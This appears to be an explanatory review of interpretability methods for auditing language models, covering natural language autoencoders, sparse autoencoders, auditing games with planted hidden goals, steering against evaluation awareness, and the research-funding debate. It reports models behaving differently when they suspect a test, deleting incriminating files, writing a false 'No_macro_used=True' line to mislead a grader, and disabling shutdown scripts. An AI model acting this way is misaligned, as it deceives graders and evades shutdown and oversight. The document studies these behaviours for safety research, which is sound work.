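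Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while auditors without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA across the response, and read in its output that the chocolate was an instance of a known reward-model bias. The SAE showed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

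An auditor that fails at least 85% of the time is unreliable. If each run independently had a 13% chance of getting the right answer, a company would need 17 runs for a 90% chance that at least one was right. At 3% per run, it would need 76. In either case, the company would still have to work out which report was correct.

Two choices made the test easier for the NLA. First, the researchers read activations from a layer just before the middle of the network, because Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for the biases there. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Second, the researchers changed the grading rules from an earlier study to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which the old rules had undervalued.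 The change seems reasonable, and they checked the grader against 22 reports marked by people, but it was bound to help a tool that provides such evidence.

The verbaliser also began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study, and it may have drawn on that instead of reading the activation. The failure at the later layer suggests that the activation mattered, since that NLA was tested on the same model. A direct control would give the verbaliser activations from an unrelated model and check whether it still mentioned the Oxford study. An auditor can use a true answer from either source, but the NLA reports what the model was computing at that moment only if the answer came from the activation.

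Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the NLA with conversation, an SAE and searches of the training data, but not with the strongest black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, which had found most of the behaviours planted through documents in AuditBench. After the 2025 game, Marks and colleagues used this kind of completion on the same model, giving it unfinished passages about an assistant with strange habits to continue as plain text. Of 500 continuations, 57 (11.4%) revealed crucial information about the biases. At that rate, 20 continuations would have about a 91% chance of including at least one that did. Marks and colleagues knew the biases when they wrote the passages, but the best example mentions only chocolate in recipes, which any auditor would notice. The NLA may therefore be the best white-box tool on this model but not the best tool overall.

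When the auditor could search the corpus that contained the invented documents, it did well without any information from the model's internals. It often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, which made the NLA almost a distraction. When the auditor also had the data from the later training stages, it tended to look for the cause in the wrong place, so the NLA improved its results.

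### Explanations that are mostly wrong in detail

NLAs invent details. One NLA's explanation of a couplet about a hungry rabbit mentioned lines of text that were not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that false claims were usually related to the text. For example, an explanation of a passage on Korean history might cite a real chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and check them by other means. Anthropic used the method this way on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

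These checks work only for an NLA's claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text. Nobody can check in the same way whether the model was thinking about its reward. If an NLA is often wrong about the text, there is little reason to trust it more about the model's thoughts.

In the summer of 2026 another group used Anthropic's published code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and had Claude Opus 4.8 score every claim in the explanations against the original passage. The share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the first step to 7.6% after reinforcement learning, although reconstruction improved.

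The group then repeated the training, this time starting from false statements Claude wrote about each passage instead of sensible guesses. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, with an FVE of 0.68 against 0.70, but fewer than 1% of its claims were plausible. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true, much as experiments with random dictionaries showed for SAEs. One reason may be that even the false explanations usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and the reconstructor relies heavily on that word.

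Training did remove some errors. When the group ended each of Claude's guesses with a call to destroy Carthage, the NLA dropped the added sentence within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space and gave the reconstructor no information.

The results on Qwen may not carry over to larger models. The group used a fifth of Anthropic's training documents. Anthropic reports that its NLA for Opus 4.6 was correct in 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details, far better than any Qwen version. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the Qwen group saw plausibility fall.

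A further experiment, on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6, suggests that part of the problem is fixable. Adding a reward for names and numbers that appear in the passage raised the share that do from 12% to 42%, with no loss in reconstruction. This is one person's result on one model, and the reward can only check facts that are in the text.

### Why the three studies disagree

SAEs contributed to two wins in 2025 but gave little help in either 2026 study, most likely because of differences in their training data. In the 2025 game, the SAEs' training text contained the invented documents. AuditBench used SAEs that Goodfire had released for the original Llama model, before anyone planted the behaviours, and the NLA study deliberately trained its SAE on general text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on the reward-pleasing Haiku, in which agents succeeded with an SAE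 trained on the planted documents and failed with one trained without them. An SAE can help sort evidence in its training data, but it is much less likely to reveal an idea missing from that data.

The studies also tested different tasks. An AuditBench auditor has to identify *what* the model does, and a large enough set of varied prompts will often reveal it. In the reward-model game, the behaviour was easy to see, and the hard part was finding out *why* the model kept adding chocolate. The NLA helped explain this but didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found. This supports the view that interpretability is more useful for explaining a known oddity than for discovering it, although the evidence comes from one planted goal.

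SAEs helped little in AuditBench, although the auditor didn't know what to look for. This conflicts with Nanda's rule that SAEs do well when nobody knows what to look for. His rule may apply to people who can follow up a vague clue, as the early solver did after reading nearly 200 features.

### How far planted faults resemble real ones

When Marks and colleagues posted their study, Nanda called auditing games one of the best ways so far to test tools for understanding models. The games still differ from a real audit in ways that favour the auditor. A planted behaviour usually comes from brief training on one subject, which leaves traces in the activations that researchers can read fairly easily. The models also conceal the behaviour poorly. Even without a prompt, the reward-pleasing Haiku mentioned the biases in 2.4% of samples, which Marks and colleagues attributed to how they had planted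 them. A real fault could come from many unrelated examples, with no document describing it.

Some planted faults may also be harder to find than real ones, because the researchers trained the models to resist the questions an auditor would ask. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best imitates future models, and they recommend testing tools on models trained in many ways.

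A real model is more likely to pick up a bad habit from examples and rewards than from documents describing it as having one. If so, the AuditBench models trained on conversations are more realistic. On these models, white-box tools gave almost no help when the training against confession was milder, and did slightly worse than plain chat when it was stricter. The results that favour interpretability, including the NLA's, come from models trained on documents describing their faults.

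None of the three studies measured false alarms. Every model had a planted fault, so the auditors were right to assume that something was wrong, and an AuditBench auditor could make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. The omission matters because honesty steering made models confess to things they didn't do. A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't know whether it has a fault, so before acting on an auditor's report, it would need to know how often that auditor reports a hidden goal in a model that has none. Studies could measure this by including some models without a planted fault.

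## Using interpretability to check real models before release

The auditing games used models with faults that researchers had planted. Defenders of interpretability can also point to work on models that a company was about to release, where nobody knew in advance what was wrong. This work is closer to the job of Amodei's MRI, but it is harder to judge because there are no known faults to check the findings against and, in most cases, the developer ran the checks, chose which results to publish and kept the weights private. Each finding therefore has to be compared with what people could have learned from the model's behaviour alone.

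### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers tested the model in 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It misbehaved in none of them, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested explained part of its low rate of deception. Behavioural testing had therefore already shown that the model often suspected a test, but not how it would act if it believed the scenarios were real.

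Ignoring every run in which the model mentions a test leaves few runs to study, and it fails if the model sometimes recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes another approach, which the company believes was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release.

To look for changes during training, the researchers first trained an SAE on the middle layer of one version of the model and used it to compare an early version with the final one. On several sets of misalignment tests, features for fake content, fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety were among the ten that strengthened most. For the 100 scenarios, they measured features only on the prompts, so the features could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about tests. Features for jailbreaks involving misaligned AIs weakened, which suggests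 that some of the improvement was real.

A simpler method pointed the same way. Logit diff amplification takes the scores that a new and an old version of a model give to each possible next token, and exaggerates the difference:

$$s_{\text{amplified}} = s_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the amplified model mentioned tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned them at all. The method needs output scores but no activations or features, so Anthropic could have found signs of silent awareness without an SAE.

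### Subtracting the awareness

To estimate how much the awareness mattered, the researchers tried to suppress it. They recorded the model's activation at the last token of two short prompts, "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They used the difference between the two activations as a steering vector, subtracting it at every token while the model worked through the scenarios again.

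Three more vectors each came from a pair of contrasting prompts, such as one about an AI being tested and one about an AI in conversation. Another ten were SAE features, four of them from the comparison of versions. The researchers adjusted the strength by hand to find the largest effect that left the model coherent, and discarded garbled transcripts.

All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, but only some of them made it misbehave. The table shows the results on three sets of tests.

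| Test set | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misbehaves, unsteered | Misbehaves, steered | Sonnet 4 misbehaves, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* summarises the case as a model that seemed to misbehave 0% of the time and turned out to do so roughly 8% of the time. The 8% is the highest rate, and most vectors gave between 1% and 5%, or nothing. If 8 of 100 runs go wrong, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 4% to 15%, and picking the highest of 14 results tends to overstate it.

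Smith and his co-authors also write that the tests were measuring evaluation awareness rather than alignment. The table supports Anthropic's milder conclusion that awareness explains some of the improvement over earlier models. On the invented scenarios, the most effective vector brought Sonnet 4.5 most of the way back to Sonnet 4's rate, but on research sabotage, steering closed only a small part of a gap of more than 40 points.

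### Why one pair of prompts was enough

Researchers had worked on SAEs for years, partly to find cleaner directions for concepts. Yet Smith and his co-authors report that the best steering vector in this case came from a single pair of prompts. They say that a year earlier they would have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier.

This is probably because the researchers knew what they wanted to suppress. Their two prompts were worded almost identically, so the difference between them was mainly the contrast between real and invented. An SAE, by contrast, is limited to the directions it learned while reconstructing text in general. None of the ten features represented an AI being evaluated. The closest labels were about fakes, fantasy, simulations or dreams, and "lessons or tests from fate or God".

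The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers scaled all the SAE features to the same length but let the lengths of the pair vectors vary. A pair vector may have done well partly because its greater length made the steering stronger. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, the SAE feature for fake content and the vector for fictional scenarios both increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The SAE also showed which concepts had strengthened without anyone naming them first, which prompt pairs could not do. In this case, however, the model was already talking about tests.

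### Restored behaviour or damage?

A steered model that misbehaves may be acting as it would outside a test. But steering may also have damaged its reasoning, or the vector may have contained something besides awareness of being tested, such as part of the model's representation of right and wrong.

To check for general damage, Anthropic subtracted ten randomly chosen SAE features of the same length as the original ones. The model mentioned tests somewhat less but never misbehaved. This is good evidence that subtracting the original SAE features did more than cause general damage. The evidence is weaker for the vectors made from prompt pairs, because their lengths didn't match the controls.

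The transcripts give mixed evidence on whether steering confused the model. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. The steered model deleted them without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have degraded its reasoning. In another scenario, confusion seems less likely because the steered model wrote that using some forbidden data would break the rules, then used it to win a competition.

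It is harder to rule out that the vectors carried some misalignment of their own. Two findings count against it. The prompt pairs don't refer to good or bad behaviour, and misbehaviour stayed at zero on the financial-crimes tests, although those tests may be less tempting. The researchers also checked whether the features predicted behaviour in 1,000 unsteered runs of an earlier version of the model. In runs with no mention of a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance, so they explain little of the natural variation in the model's behaviour.

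A stronger check requires a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a parallel project that trained models to act differently during evaluation. Researchers can steer such a model and see whether it returns to its known behaviour or does something new. They can also steer a model that is known to behave well both in and outside tests. If it starts misbehaving, the steering vector is causing the misbehaviour.

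### Awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 did not mention

When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it suppressed awareness using only vectors made from prompt pairs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model also describes better-matched controls, made from pairs of sentences on unrelated matters, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. One of the four awareness vectors moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. The other three and the controls had much smaller effects. The steered model still misbehaved less than an unsteered Sonnet 4.5.

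Anthropic offers two possible explanations for this. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in ordinary use than in tests. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would also guard against misuse in ordinary use, and steering would exaggerate the risk. Steering alone can't distinguish between them, but comparing the results with real misuse attempts might.

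The UK government's AI Security Institute studied test awareness without looking inside the model. In its figures for the system card, Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than earlier models but was better at recognising them.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
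| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

So a behavioural method alone showed that the model could recognise things it did not mention. But the method involved asking the model, and a question can prompt a model to combine clues that it had not combined while doing the task.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to detect evaluation awareness while the model was working, using a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into text. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 explanations mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of responses met this standard on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Only 2 of 50 responses from Anthropic's internal coding work met it, and both came from conversations about designing evaluations.

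A response counts as aware if even one of its 50 explanations mentions an evaluation, so a few mistaken explanations could inflate the measure. If 1% of explanations mentioned an evaluation by mistake, about 39% of responses would count as aware. The low rate on coding work suggests that mistakes were much rarer, but with only 50 responses, the true rate there could be as high as about 13%. The changes under manipulation are better evidence. Steering towards evaluation awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it on all six evaluations tested, and more realistic prompts did not raise it on any of 11. The researchers warn that the measure is useful for comparing conditions but does not estimate how strongly the model believes it is being evaluated.

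They didn't compare the NLA with a linear probe or a follow-up question, and they acknowledge that either might work. The NLA also missed awareness that the model expressed in its text. On a blackmail test, the model mentioned being evaluated more often than the NLA detected it, and the NLA's explanations did not mention a test even for tokens next to such remarks. The effect of steering on unspoken awareness is also disputed. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on the card, concludes that steering reduced spoken awareness but had little effect on unspoken awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reanalysed the audit and found that both kinds fell steadily with stronger steering on three evaluations. The other six showed too little awareness to measure.

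### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Reading the outputs revealed the fault but not its cause. In one case, the user wrote that their mother was sleeping in the next room while they sat up at 3 a.m. drinking vodka, and the model answered in Russian. The explanations of its activations mentioned Russian at the word "next", before the vodka appeared, and an SAE feature for Russia became active at the same word. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the vodka with champagne, the model still answered in Russian.

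They found the same pattern in five transcripts, each with a different language, which made them suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. A model trained on these would learn to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues. They later found such examples in the training data. The system card, published in February 2026, reported that the model represented the language early, and the paper reported the cause in May.

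This is the best diagnosis in the pre-release record, because the researchers could check it without trusting the tool that suggested it. A simpler search might also have worked. Once people noticed that English prompts were getting answers in other languages, they could have run a language detector over the training data to find prompts and answers that didn't match. The NLA's output suggested a specific place to look, but the paper doesn't report how much time that saved.

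In another investigation, internal evidence was misleading at first. Researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 as though the tool had returned it. Features related to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model was lying. An attribution graph suggested instead that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that more than on the tool's result. The deception features became active only after it had given the answer, as if it had noticed the mismatch too late. Researchers could also test this explanation behaviourally by rigging the tool on problems too hard for the model to solve without it. If the model then reported the tool's answers accurately, that would support the explanation.

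### Claude Mythos Preview and the grader

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) covered a wider range of internal checks, including monitoring activations during reinforcement learning and studying destructive actions, cover-ups and unspoken awareness of tests. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, steering the model towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering it towards negative emotions made them less common. The direction of this effect is counterintuitive, and it resembles the earlier finding that a "happiness" vector made Llama 2 comply with harmful requests.

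In the most striking example, from training, the model was told not to use macros in a piece of code but used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's explanations described this as a way to mislead whoever was grading the task, although nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader. Reading the code reveals the false claim, and a short program could catch similar ones. The NLA's explanations also attribute a motive to the model, which is much harder to verify.

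The researchers tested this kind of claim in a toy example with Opus 4.6. The system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd one, so comparing the two prompts already showed that the reward clue mattered. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector. This vector increased odd answers more than a random vector did, which suggests that the explanation captured something the model was using. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

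An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it explains, so running it on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Audits often involve longer transcripts, so auditors have to choose which passages to examine. Probes and SAEs need less compute, so auditors can run them on far more text.

### Persona features at OpenAI

OpenAI used SAEs to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers compared a model's features before and after such fine-tuning, much as Anthropic later compared versions of Sonnet 4.5. They found several features for misaligned personas. The most influential, a "toxic persona" feature, responded strongly to quotations from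 morally questionable characters. Steering the model with this feature could produce or suppress the misalignment, and the feature's activity helped predict which models were misaligned.

This plausibly explains why the bad behaviour spreads. Fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model had already learned from its training text, and that character behaves badly in all contexts. A feature's label alone would be weak evidence for this explanation, but the steering results make it more convincing.

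Researchers had discovered emergent misalignment without SAEs, by asking fine-tuned models unrelated questions. OpenAI also restored good behaviour without SAE features, by further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. The features are most useful if they reveal problems that the questions would miss. For developers who can't change the training data, Smith et al. describe an approach in which researchers prevented emergent misalignment by removing the activation patterns for unwanted concepts during fine-tuning. This uses the model's internals to control what it learns, without requiring a full explanation of the misalignment.

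### When Gemini seemed to resist shutdown

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a similar question about motive but answered it with prompts. Models were solving a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that they would be shut down if they asked for the next one. They could disable the shutdown script, which was also in the terminal, and some did, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. One might reasonably have suspected a drive for self-preservation.

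The team started by reading the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time. The model seemed confused because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down, and it sometimes put the problems first. When the researchers told it explicitly that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied every time. According to Smith and his co-authors, they stopped there because the simple method had worked, and tools that read the activations of so large a model would have been expensive.

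The result supports the innocent explanation well, since a model determined to survive would have had no reason to obey the clearer instruction. But Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Smith and his co-authors guess that these models treat the script as another coding puzzle, but they could not investigate because the weights are private.

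The same team read transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning and found some evaluation awareness, as well as signs of frustration such as "My trust in reality is fading". This also required no access to activations. Reading transcripts works when a model writes down what drives its behaviour, as Gemini did. In the macro example, Mythos Preview did not, so the only evidence in its output was the false claim.

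### Effects on release decisions

Internal checks have changed how much Anthropic trusts its tests, but no published case shows a finding from a model's internals stopping or delaying a release. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 after the steering experiments and judged it very likely one of the most trustworthy systems available. It wrote that none of the increases in misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.6 reached levels that affected its deployment assessment. It did restrict Mythos Preview to selected partners, but attributes that decision largely to the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, which it had measured with capability tests.

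Behavioural evidence has more clearly affected what testers were willing to conclude. Anthropic declined to publish full results for one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often said it was being tested, according to the system card quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 for a similar reason. An early version had often said it was being tested, and Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments.

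This is also the best argument for continuing the internal checks. When a model recognises tests, more tests of the same kind add little, and convincing ones are hard to write because models can often detect text written by other models. Steering gives a rough idea of the behaviour the tests might miss, but not a reliable rate. Outsiders currently have to take the developer's word for such estimates. Repeating the Sonnet 4.5 experiment requires the model's weights, and checking the cause of the language switching requires its training data.

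## What the record implies for where effort should go

The results so far are enough to decide which tools to use today. To decide how many people should work on interpretability, a funder also has to estimate what another year of work would produce and what the same people would achieve elsewhere. Most researchers in this dispute accept much the same results but disagree about those estimates.

| Position | What supporters take from the record | What they also have to assume | Conclusion |
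|---|---|---|---|
| Scale down | Years of work have produced few tools that beat simple methods | Future returns will resemble past ones, and the money would do more good elsewhere | Spend less, and plan as if interpretability will fail |
| Change the method | Partial understanding has been useful, while complete reverse-engineering is still far off | Success on today's models predicts success on later ones | Judge all work by results on tasks, and try the simplest method first |
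| Keep the ambitious aim | Explanations of small models have become simpler and more rigorous | Short-term results are a poor guide to which research will matter most | Keep paying for attempts at full understanding |

### Scaling down

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in their AI Frontiers essay that companies and research institutes have spent millions of dollars on interpretability over 15 years, and that none of the findings has held up. They think the attention the field gets should depend on its track record, not on the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers close to them. They would cut its resources but let some exploration continue, and they advise planning as if the approach won't work.

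Their planning advice and their budget advice need different support. They list five methods or findings that disappointed. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of what five failures imply. If $n$ attempts have all failed and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

which is about 14% for five failures. The rule treats the attempts as alike and starts from complete ignorance about the success rate, so the figure is only illustrative. A 14% chance is a good reason not to build a safety plan around a tool that doesn't exist yet. It isn't enough to justify a budget cut, because a one-in-seven chance of reliably inspecting a dangerous model might be worth a great deal.

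The field's age also overstates how much work has gone into it. In the introduction to a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, the podcast host Robert Wiblin writes that the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. If it grew from 5 people to 200 at a constant percentage rate, nearly four-fifths of the work over that period would fall in the last two years. This is only a partial defense of the field, since SAEs received much of that recent effort and still lost to linear probes and prompts. Nanda thinks mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular relative to other AI safety research.

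The weakest step in the argument for moving money out of mechanistic interpretability is the assumption that it would do more good elsewhere. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, but some of its early results also shrank when other researchers tested them. They don't show how well other safety research would do on the same tests, such as whether it beats a simple baseline and whether outsiders can replicate its results. OpenAI fixed GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 by watching how the model behaved and adjusting its training, so those methods do have a track record. But companies already pay for much of that work because it improves their products, so an extra dollar from a safety funder probably achieves less there than the average dollar does.

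### DeepMind's change of strategy

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives three main reasons for its new direction. First, models now misbehave in ways worth investigating, such as recognising when they are being tested, which researchers had predicted for years but hardly saw before 2025. Second, the team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, both its own and others'. Third, most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that matters now, in which large models act as agents and write long chains of reasoning.

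They also doubt that complete reverse-engineering is within reach. Networks compensate when researchers disable a component, as the backup heads did in the indirect-object circuit, which makes causal tests harder to interpret. SAEs still leave a large reconstruction error, and at least some of it is meaningful content, because larger dictionaries capture concepts that smaller ones had left in the error.

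DeepMind researchers spent much of 2024 designing SAEs that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a smaller error meant or how small it had to be for an SAE to be useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he learned little in the first half of that year. The team learned much more once it tried SAEs on detection and unlearning. The researchers call the earlier approach a significant tactical error. They cut back SAE work because the technique wasn't useful enough to justify the field's investment in it, although they did not consider it useless.

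That decision is a sound inference from record to spending. The team compared one tool with cheaper tools on the same tasks, and moved its effort when the cheaper ones won. The new strategy generalises the procedure:

1. Choose a goal that matters for future AI systems, such as stopping models from behaving differently under test.
2. Find a proxy task, which is a measurable version of the goal on a model that exists now.
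3. Try prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's reasoning before anything more complicated.
4. Develop a new method only if these fail, and compare it with them.

For exploratory work, the team sets a deadline, ideally two weeks, by which researchers should find a task that confirms their insight or drop the project. The team would judge ambitious work by the same standard. It also warns that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do well on a test containing such remarks but miss lies that come without them.

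One team's experience with one technique is weak evidence for advice to a whole field. The post's main example also doesn't fit the advice well. According to the post, the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests began when Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic wondered what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The group likes to explore first and finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check. The DeepMind researchers attribute the group's success to its good judgment and its early access to new models and private training data, which most researchers lack. If they are right, funders might achieve more by getting outside researchers similar access than by asking every applicant for a proxy task.

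The strategy also assumes that results on today's tasks predict results on tomorrow's. One commenter on the post doubted this for prefilling, in which a researcher writes the start of a model's reply. Prefilling works well on current models, but the commenter expects more capable ones to notice it. Researchers could test the assumption by recording which methods work best on a problem now and repeating the comparison on later models. Until someone does, success on a proxy task is good evidence about current models but weaker evidence about the future models that worry people most.

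### Keeping the ambitious aim

A commenter named Richard objected that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world, and then considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. Another commenter, Rohin, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, which can greatly reduce the risks from AI.

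Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for curiosity-driven research because people remember them for succeeding. A funder would also need to know how many curiosity-driven programmes achieved nothing. The DeepMind researchers concede that undirected research may produce more of the biggest discoveries, and they want some of the field to pursue it. But they think researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. They also admit they find it hard to tell how crowded ambitious work is, so the two sides are arguing about a share of effort that nobody has measured.

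*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes the most careful historical case for curiosity-driven research. Galileo improved the telescope with lenses he ground from Venetian glass, made by an industry built on decoration and spectacles. He had no practical reason to point it at the sky, yet he found the moons of Jupiter. After a reader objected that Galileo was already working on whether the Earth moves, Bau revised the text to say so. Bau also recounts that Galileo had first shown Venice's senators distant ships, hours before anyone could see them unaided. Anyone could therefore check that the telescope worked before he used it on something unknown. Most claims about what a model is thinking have no comparable check.

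Bau adds that the most important aim of interpretability is to help people understand and learn from AI, ahead of catching deceptive models. Poor results on safety tasks matter less to a funder who shares that aim. But someone who raises money for interpretability on safety grounds can't then justify it by its scientific interest when prompting works better than the tools.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, accepts that ambitious interpretability work needs measurable progress and thinks it has made some. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing out values, which gives a few clues at a time, and understanding the mechanism to using a proper debugger. He argues that people with this understanding would be more likely to notice when a safety method was about to stop working.

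Gao's evidence is a comparison with the 2022 indirect-object circuit, which used more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each and left out the MLPs. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team's test was also stricter, because it replaced everything else with its average over all the training text instead of only the task's own sentences. But the team trained these small models from scratch to be easier to interpret, so the result shows only that people can build such models. Gao's view that the method will extend to existing models is still a guess.

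Gao also says that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest existing tests. Researchers therefore use weaker tests, and have little incentive to publish an honest result that looks less impressive than an older one. Funders could fix this by paying for stricter tests. Gao also names a possible milestone, an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018. That goal would let outsiders see whether ambitious work is advancing without requiring it to outperform prompting in the near term.

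*the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 essay, argues that such separate measures are necessary. It describes two scoreboards, one for what researchers have learned about a model and one for how far a method has moved a chosen metric. When researchers try to keep both, they tend to favor the metric because everyone can read it. The essay's example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into sentences. Nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given sentence, so according to the essay, NLAs probably don't yield understanding. They may also fail as safety monitors because they can describe thoughts that the activation doesn't contain.

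This objection is a strong one for tasks that measure only control. If steering suppresses a behaviour, the metric changes whether or not anyone has learned why. The DeepMind researchers answer that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for instance by asking researchers to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. A wrong explanation would usually fail that test. This answers part of the objection, but a two-week deadline will still favour insights that are quick to confirm.

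A third proposal, from the December 2025 post *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, is to train AI assistants to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. One part of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another answers questions using only that list, so people can inspect what the answers relied on. The tasks have checkable answers, and the method can use more data and computing power. The post presumes that an assistant with enough of both would come to understand the whole model. Experiments with NLAs give reason for caution, because the NLAs became better at reconstructing activations while many of their claims remained false.

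### Are sparse autoencoders better at discovery?

Researchers could choose among these positions more easily if they knew which tools suited which tasks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are weak at acting on known concepts but powerful at discovering unknown ones. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher can't name in advance the concept that answers the question, even if the concept is familiar. Detecting harmful requests starts from a known concept, while finding out what makes a news headline popular requires discovering unknown ones.

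SAEs are plausibly more useful for discovery than for detection, for two reasons. An SAE adds no information to an activation, so it has no natural advantage in detection, but it does produce a list of fairly precise candidates that is short enough to search. A faulty feature also does less harm in discovery, because researchers can check the resulting hypothesis without the SAE. For example, if a feature leads them to suspect that headlines about protest attract readers, they can label the headlines directly and test the idea.

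Some evidence for SAEs comes from studies with proper baselines. In the headline study, led by Movva, an SAE trained on text representations produced more statistically significant hypotheses than language model prompts, topic models or short word sequences, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained SAEs on an image model and checked their features against labelled objects not used in training. The SAEs matched the labels better than three standard unsupervised methods, although they were no better at reconstruction.

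These studies look for patterns in text and images. The evidence is worse for finding faults in models. Peng and colleagues cite Anthropic's attribution graphs, but Anthropic's researchers did not systematically compare the graphs with simpler methods. Peng and colleagues also expect SAEs to be useful for finding a language model's undesirable behaviours. AuditBench tested this with an auditor that didn't know what to look for, and SAEs gave little benefit.

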